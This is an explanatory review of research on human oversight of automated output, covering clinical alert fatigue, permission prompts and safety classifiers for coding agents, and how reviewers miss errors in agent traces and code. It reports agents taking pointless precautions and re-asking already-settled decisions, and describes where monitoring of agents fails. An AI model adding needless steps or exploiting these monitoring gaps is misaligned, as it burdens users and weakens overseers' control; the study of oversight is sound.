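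In *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support*, showing a reminder about four times as often didn't change how often clinicians clicked its link. After a redesign, the reminder appeared 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12, but clinicians clicked the link 0.67 times per patient both before and after the change.

Ancker and colleagues also describe more worrying research. Baseman and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week reduced recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Miller, Boro and colleagues (2011) studied alerts about interactions with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time.

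The warfarin result is especially relevant to exhaustive AI output because experts had judged which overrides were wrong. It suggests that minor warnings can make people miss important ones, not just make them more willing to dismiss all warnings. However, the study was small, and because it was observational, patients with more alerts may simply have been harder to treat.

### Removing alerts and ranking them by severity

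The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts. When one hospital removed irrelevant alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to Ancker and colleagues. They recommend removing repeated alerts for the same patient, but their study didn't test this. Removing the alerts that people override most would also lower the override rate somewhat, even if nobody paid more attention to the rest.

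Choosing which warnings to remove is difficult. van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked doctors and pharmacists at a Dutch hospital whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 alerts that doctors often overrode. Turning them off throughout the hospital proved problematic, because doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients. An alert that is useless to a heart specialist may prevent a surgeon from making a mistake. Similarly, if experts and novices read the same AI report, a caveat that is useless to the experts may prevent a novice from making a mistake.

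Hospitals can also keep their alerts but make the serious ones stand out. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Doctors there complied with 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital.

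Doctors at the first hospital complied with 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the second. They also complied with 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34%, but this isn't a fair test of the display because the first hospital used hard stops for these alerts, which block the order altogether. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers didn't measure whether doctors were right to comply.

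Adding a severity level to the text of each alert had a different result. When van der Sijs did this at another hospital, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. This may have been an improvement if the label helped them dismiss minor alerts, but a problem if they also dismissed serious ones. The tiered display, like the drug adverts with bold red side effects, suggests that making important warnings look different can help without removing anything.

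Clinicians can also respond well to unranked alerts if the alerts are well chosen. In a pilot trial of alerts about a group of blood thinners, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports that clinicians changed their order after 34.2% of alerts. The researchers had tested the alerts with users and included only recommendations that had clear consensus.

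### Forcing doctors to respond

If doctors ignore an important alert, the software can make it harder to override. Strom and colleagues tried this with an alert about prescribing warfarin with a common antibiotic, a combination that greatly increases the risk of bleeding. In their design, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", the software blocked the order unless the clinician confirmed, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

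The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts under the new system and 13.5% under the existing one. Before the trial, the university's review board had thought the new alert was so clearly effective that withholding it from anyone would be unethical. The board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had temporarily gone without a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

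Judged only by how many clinicians obeyed it, this alert was one of the most successful in medicine. It worked by raising their threshold for prescribing the combination, even for patients who needed it. A blocking prompt from an AI system could have the same drawback, and the delay would matter more to an engineer in an emergency.

A milder requirement is that people explain why they are overriding an alert. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 122 trials. Systems improved care by 4.8 percentage points more if they required an acknowledgement and a reason, and by 4.4 points more if they let clinicians carry out the recommended action directly from the alert. Only 17 of the trials had considered alert fatigue in their design. Their improvement was 1.7 points larger, which could be due to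 chance (95% interval −3.5 to 6.8). These comparisons are between different trials, so other differences between the trials may explain the results.

### Do alerts improve care?

Alerts can prevent some mistakes even when doctors override most of them. Kwan and colleagues found that decision support increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Similarly, the flight-simulator aid improved overall performance even though it introduced new errors.

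Better care did not lead to much better health. In the 30 trials that measured clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. The effects on care varied widely. The top quarter of improvements ranged from 10 to 62 percentage points, and the researchers couldn't identify what made these systems work so well.

One of the largest trials tested alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals to an alert or usual care. The alert appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record, and it offered a set of relevant tests but didn't recommend a treatment.

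The alerts led clinicians to record the condition more often (for 70% of patients with an alert and 63% without one) and to order slightly more tests and intravenous fluids. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with an alert had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without one.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. The researchers decided to compare teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, and these two hospitals had just 765 of the patients, so the difference could be due to chance. The measured changes in care didn't explain it. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that extra information is harmless. The researchers had enrolled patients without asking for their consent, partly because they thought an alert was unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

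A likely reason for the disappointing overall result is that the alert identified a condition with many causes and left clinicians to work out what to do. False alarms can't explain the result, since the patients did meet the definition of kidney injury. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a later meta-analysis, also found that such alerts changed clinical practice but were unlikely to reduce deaths by as much as 10%.

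Wilson's team then tried a more specific alert. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* describes how it appeared when clinicians opened the drug-ordering page, named the patient's current medicines that could harm the kidneys, and linked to where clinicians could stop them. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that clinicians stopped significantly more of these medicines, though patients' outcomes improved in only one subgroup.

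*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier studies of kidney alerts that did not assign patients at random, and seven of them found that patients did better. The three randomised trials were less favourable, and some found signs of harm. Most of the evidence for removing alerts or ranking them by severity comes from studies without random assignment, so it may be too optimistic in the same way.

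## How well do people check the work of AI agents?

A medical alert interrupts a doctor who is doing the work. An AI agent does the work itself, and a person checks it, either by approving actions one at a time or by reviewing the result at the end. Research from 2026 suggests that people miss many errors both ways, but for different reasons. People who approve single actions rarely see a dangerous one and seem to look less closely over time, while those who review finished work may look carefully but still not check the part that is wrong.

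### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software by changing files and running commands on the user's computer. Some commands can delete data or send it to outsiders, so Claude Code has usually shown a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default. The first reason given in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

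A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users are careless, just as a high override rate doesn't show whether doctors are. If 3% of the proposed actions were unwanted, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 97%. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random without reading any would have the same approval rate.

Claude Code's users are willing to reject what Claude proposes: they turn down 39% of the plans it describes before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single actions. That may be true, but plans are also easier to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

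Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

### One dangerous command

To find out what people approve, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company, to do coding work in a workspace set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

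Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's results didn't change with the length of the session.

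These numbers may not apply directly to real work, for several reasons. The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers who do. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether people who miss one would catch the next. People who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach the later prompts, which may explain part of the decline over time. Anthropic also had a product change to justify, and it chose the kind of commands its classifier is meant to block.

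Anthropic's earlier results for the classifier were less impressive. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Some of those 52 actions were in the test set because an Anthropic employee had refused them, so people do sometimes stop dangerous actions in their own work. They also know what they have agreed to, while the classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

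Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to use and an AI model graded the harm.

Even so, Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include undoing a configuration change on a company's website. The advice makes sense if people review such changes carefully, but the experiment suggests that a permission prompt often doesn't make them do so.

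Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so their sensitivity is unknown. If the testers, who rejected 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, also rejected 3% of harmless ones, which is the share of all prompts that real users reject, their sensitivity (d′) would be 0.93. At the same sensitivity, testers who caught only 5% of dangerous commands would reject only 0.5% of harmless ones. The decline could mean that testers had stopped reading, or that they were reading as before but needed a stronger reason to object.

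### Why people miss rare problems

Airport screeners and radiologists have a similar task, because almost every bag or scan they see is harmless. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching for a target in a picture miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30% or 40% just because targets became less frequent.

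Extremely rare targets can be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between conditions where targets were rare (in 1% to 30% of pictures) and conditions where about half the pictures contained one. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations towards saying that no target was present, a very large effect. Sensitivity hardly changed, and the small difference (0.13) could be due to chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the true average shift may be smaller, though its direction is clear.

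One leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want more evidence before they call something a target. An agent's user might similarly read less of each command and need a more obvious danger before rejecting it.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Telling people after each picture whether they were right made the effect larger, probably because they kept learning that there had been nothing to find. A user who approves 50 commands and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback.

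Rarity can also make people less accepting. When people sort items into categories without being told whether they are right, they sometimes put more borderline items into a category as it becomes rare. An overseer who never learns how approved actions turned out might therefore become too suspicious when bad actions are rare.

The low-prevalence effect cannot explain everything in Anthropic's experiment either. People in search experiments know what they are looking for, but nobody had asked Anthropic's testers to look for dangerous commands, and some may not have recognised one. The testers missed about 83% of these commands even early in a session, before they had seen many harmless prompts, which suggests that repetition made an existing problem worse.

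The low-prevalence effect is also hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. The effect disappeared when people had to pick whichever item looked most like the target, but this amounts to raising an alarm on every picture. When researchers then asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

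Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 more pictures that each contained a T, which they pointed out after the participant answered. In that condition, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

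In a second experiment, the target could be a T or an O, and planted targets helped people find a letter more when that letter was planted often. Airports already add fake weapons to X-ray images to train and monitor screeners. If the same pattern holds for AI agents, planting fake file deletions among an agent's prompts might help users notice real deletions but not a leak of private data.

### Reviewing an agent's finished work

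An overseer can also let the agent finish and then check the result. Many agents leave a trace of their steps, reasons and screenshots to make this possible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that tested how well people find errors this way. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company.

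In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The results were wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money.

The mistakes were often small. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. In the pizza task that went wrong, the trace listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using an official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

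Most participants complained that the trace was too long or repetitive, but the study didn't compare it with a shorter one, so it can't show that the length caused the errors. Some errors were also matters of opinion. For example, one participant noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

The researchers then designed three ways to summarise a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited summary described the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick next to each requirement the agent had met. For a question about a train fare on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered Friday trains. An assumption might be that someone buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

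Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, used these summaries to judge whether finished answers were correct. They could also open the full trace.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

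People using the specification got the best results but took the longest, partly because they went back to the full trace more often. This comparison is only a rough guide because each summary came with its own three questions, two of which had wrong answers, and one unusually hard question could explain much of the difference.

Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The steps in a flowchart of the aquarium task could all look sensible, because the error was in one of the numbers. Similarly, an AI system investigating an outage could look in all the right places but misread one timestamp.

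On average, participants liked the full trace less than any summary but ranked it the most useful for checking, because of its detail. Detail may reassure people that they could check an answer, even if they would rarely read enough of it to do so.

### Faster checking and more confident mistakes

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking on an item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers asked them to spend about five minutes on each answer.

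| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

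The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages the researchers report. They show that the new interface didn't help people catch more errors. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer wrong rejections.

People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though with so few cases this could be due to chance. People who missed an error were also more confident with the new interface. That difference is barely statistically significant, and the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as independent.

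The ticks next to the requirements may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. One participant said that the system seemed completely certain about every tick.

The new interface contained everything in the old one and more, so this experiment doesn't compare a long output with a short one. It shows that making a long trace easier to navigate can save time without making people better at finding errors. Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday life, especially if little was at stake.

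### Where checking fails

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked what people did while checking an agent's work. The 36 participants, who ranged from beginners to advanced programmers, completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a visible failure, flagged by an automatic check, in two others. In the last two, it had a silent defect: the code was wrong but still passed the check.

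The researchers told participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, change it or question the agent. They still fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results.

One task was to calculate what a member owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal it, and testing a cancelled charge would not.

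By tracing each participant's actions, Dissanayake and colleagues found out where the checking of the 43 unresolved defects had stopped.

| How far the participant got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
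| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Few people skipped checking altogether. The most common problem was running checks that couldn't have revealed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, without considering what those tests would leave out. One participant ran the supplied tests and, when they passed, "assumed the solution was correct".

Participants who produced evidence of a defect usually recognised and fixed it. In 35 such cases, they recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without going through these steps. Their main difficulty was deciding what to test. This fits the earlier finding that people catch errors more easily when they have something specific to check.

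Neither the rarity of errors nor the length of the code can explain why reviewers missed them. A third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible failure, so most of the code was faulty. Each task involved only a single function. A reviewer can miss an error even in a short output that they have good reason to suspect, if they don't know what would expose it.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of the defects they failed to resolve. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of these 43 defects. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught the defect.

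They also spent longer on silent defects that they caught (10.8 minutes on average) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the code, so the figures don't show how much more checking would have been enough. People who caught defects also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A system that measured attention by clicks and keystrokes could easily misclassify this time as inactivity.

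Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and beginners 16.7%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

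### What a visible failure changes

A visible failure may make reviewers more alert, but a single success afterward may be enough to restore their trust. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the result is only suggestive.

Feedback had a more promising effect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects before the feedback and 51.4% after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised more defects, and their tests seemed better targeted. Everyone received the feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice instead.

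People often learned from the feedback here that code they had trusted was faulty, so this is consistent with the finding that feedback strengthens the low-prevalence effect.

### When agents do more than they need to

Agents can also give overseers more to check by doing unnecessary work. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents take precautions that the available information shows are pointless, such as backing up files that are easy to recreate. Depending on the AI model, agents did this in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. Some also asked users to confirm decisions they had already made, which adds another prompt to approve.

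Twenty experienced developers rated 800 runs in which the agent had completed its task. In half of the runs the agent had also taken unnecessary precautions, but the developers didn't know which runs these were. They gave them an average satisfaction rating of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the others. They would have accepted the result as it was in 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions and 78% of those without.

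This is another exception to the pattern that people rate fuller output as more helpful. The developers were judging code that someone would have to maintain, and their instructions asked them to consider how easy that would be. Unnecessary code stays in the project, whereas a reader loses a few seconds at most to an unnecessary paragraph in an answer. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how long the developers took, so the ratings don't show how much the extra work slowed their reviews.

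Automated tests are unlikely to remove this burden. Of the runs with unnecessary precautions, 92.7% still passed the tests for their task, so a person would have to find the extra work by reading. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that agents' code changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions in a standard set of programming problems. They also warn that an agent's tests of its own code aren't independent evidence, because someone still has to check that the tests match what the user wanted.

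AI reviewers also have trouble when they must review too much at once. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that AI judges caught more errors when they reviewed longer sequences of planned actions. But the judges also rejected sound plans more often, largely because they couldn't see the results of the earlier steps.

Missing information caused the problem in that case, but extra information can also cause mistakes. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Adding them made the classifier do worse on the dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to justify itself. When the classifier received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also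 blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

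## When does checking an AI answer take longer than it saves?

Even when an AI's answer is right, it slows people down if reading and checking it takes longer than doing the job without the AI. It is harder to tell how much of that delay comes from the answer's length, because wrong answers also take extra time.

### A condition for saving time

On average, AI help saves time only if

r + v + p × d < u

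where r is the time spent reading the answer, v is the time spent checking it, p is the chance that it misleads the person anyway, d is the time needed to recover from that, and u is the time the job takes without AI.

In the website example, suppose the engineer reads 240 words a minute, spends three minutes checking either report, and has a 20% chance of following a wrong diagnosis, which would waste 15 minutes. Without AI, the engineer would take ten minutes to find the cause.

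| | Long report (1,200 words) | Short report (80 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Checking | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Average time lost to wrong diagnoses | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 11 minutes | 6 minutes 20 seconds |

The long report adds a minute to the engineer's work on average, and the short one saves 3 minutes 40 seconds. But people who judged AI agents' finished answers took at least 6.5 minutes per answer on average. If the engineer's check took 6.5 minutes, the short report would save only ten seconds.

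The table assumes that both reports are equally likely to mislead. If the short one leaves out a fact that would have exposed a wrong diagnosis, it will mislead more often. It becomes the slower choice when

(p for the short report − p for the long report) × d > reading time saved

The short report takes 4 minutes 40 seconds less to read than the long one. If a wrong diagnosis adds 15 minutes, the short report loses that advantage once it misleads the engineer 31 percentage points more often than the long one. If a wrong diagnosis adds an hour, 8 points is enough. In that case, if the long report misleads the engineer 2% of the time and the short one 12%, the long report takes 9.2 minutes on average and the short one 10.5, so only the long report saves time.

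The time without AI has to include the time the engineer would spend on approaches that fail, or the comparison will understate how much time AI saves. The result also depends on whose time is counted. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, an opinion piece by Tate and Yang, describes employees who use AI to produce a 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert, who then needs hours to correct it. The organisation may not save time even though the employee does. The piece gives no measurements, but a study that timed only the employee would leave out the hours the expert spent on corrections.

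### Small delays and long queues

When an overseer handles a stream of items, each extra minute spent on one also delays the items behind it. For a single reviewer, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of items the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. If ten items arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle 12, the average is 1/(12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes. If longer outputs cut the reviewer's speed to 10.5 items per hour, the average becomes two hours. Each review takes only 43 seconds longer, about the time it takes to read 170 words. But the reviewer now has spare capacity for half an item per hour instead of two, so a backlog takes much longer to clear.

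The formula assumes that items arrive at random around a steady average rate, that nobody withdraws an item, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took the same time, the averages would be about 17 and 63 minutes, which is nearly as steep an increase. The formula also assumes that the queue has run long enough to settle. This close to full capacity, settling takes days of continuous arrivals, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would see shorter delays. If items arrive at least as fast as the reviewer can handle them, the queue keeps growing.

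Reviewers may check less when more items are waiting, so assuming a constant review speed can also be wrong. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research showing that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents had lower average validity. Naito argues that proper review is possible only while the total time the items need stays within the time reviewers have. If that total grew by 30% a year and the available time stayed fixed, halving the time per item would postpone overload by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical and its growth rates are assumed, but it shows why shortening outputs can't compensate indefinitely if their number keeps growing.

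### AI-drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have tested whether AI saves doctors time when they answer patients' messages. The software shows the doctor the patient's message and a draft reply. The doctor can edit the draft or start with a blank page.

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who had not volunteered. The data covered 10,679 replies.

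Drafts did not clearly save physicians time overall. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they started a reply (95% interval 5.2% to 41.0%), including the time spent reading the draft. The time they then spent replying fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. Before the trial, physicians in the first group typically read for 26 seconds and replied for 70, so these changes amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of replying.

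Replies also became 17.9% longer, though physicians didn't always keep the full draft. In one example, a physician kept only the first sentence of a 103-word draft and sent a 59-word reply. The draft suggested considering an X-ray, but the physician wanted to examine the patient first.

Other studies also found little or no time saved. In a five-week pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports no change in the time clinicians spent reading, writing or replying overall, although their scores for task load and emotional exhaustion improved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or previously collected messages. Drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.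 Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply, even when it takes as long. That would be a benefit, but it means clinicians' impressions are a poor guide to the time they save.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York and found a more favourable result. Drafts reduced the time to answer a message by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

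Reading those unused drafts could easily cancel out the time saved. Four messages went unanswered for every one that got an answer. If each answer was 20 seconds faster, spending five seconds on each of the four unnecessary drafts, enough to read about 20 words, would use up the saving. The study didn't measure how long staff spent on these drafts, and staff may have ignored many of them.

### Programmers who write faster than others can review

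Experienced programmers can also misjudge whether AI saves them time. In 2025, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

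The time-saving condition suggests two reasons for this. These developers knew their projects well, so they needed relatively little time without AI. They also accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated, so they often spent time reading and testing code they then threw away.

METR's later results are more favourable to AI. In February 2026, it estimated that developers who returned from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster. METR warned that the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, but developers may well still misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

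These trials timed the person using the AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also examined what happened to the people who reviewed the results. The study followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per developer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

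By April 2026, developers were making 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. About a 1.5-fold increase was associated with each developer's own use of AI, and the rest came from a rise among all developers that may or may not have been due to AI. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise. Developers who started using AI made 44% more pull requests in newer projects but only 12% more in older ones, which could be due to chance. Old code was also less favourable to AI in METR's first trial.

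Across the company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. According to the queue formula, a reviewer who was already busy would have fallen further and further behind, but the company kept up by having people review less.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
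|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The stable share of reverted changes is some evidence that this did no sudden damage. But developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. The researchers also had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. The study therefore doesn't show that the company saved as much time as its pull requests suggest, since some of the saving may have come from skipping checks that were needed.

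### Sending fewer answers to a human

Reviewers can also save time by checking only the answers that an AI is unsure about, as in the DeepMind fact-checking study.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers calculated what would happen if a hospital accepted the more confident answers and sent the rest to a clinician. They used half the cases to set a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test that threshold.

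Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, answering 72.8% and 72.5% of the questions correctly. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, clinicians would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors. Its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

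This difference could matter a lot to a busy reviewer. If a workload required ten reviews an hour with GPT-5.4, it would require about 7.6 with Sonnet 5. For a reviewer who can handle 12 an hour, the average time in the queue would fall from 30 minutes to under 14. An accurate confidence score is only a few characters long, so it can save time without leaving out anything the reviewer needs.

However, no clinicians took part. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which is optimistic given how often people missed errors in the experiments on AI agents. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would have needed at least 80.5%.

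The size of the gap also depends on the target. Some systems used only a few confidence values, so the researchers couldn't set the threshold exactly where they wanted it. Of two systems with identical accuracy, the one with better confidence scores needed more review (61.9% against 33.9%) because its nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary.

### Time lost to length and time lost to error

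In the website example, halving the length of the long report would save 2.5 minutes, while halving the chance of being misled would save 1.5 minutes. The company couldn't work out which to do first from a study that recorded only the total of 11 minutes. To measure the two effects, researchers would need to randomly assign people long or short versions of the same answers, some of them wrong, and record reading, checking and recovery times separately. None of the field studies above did this.

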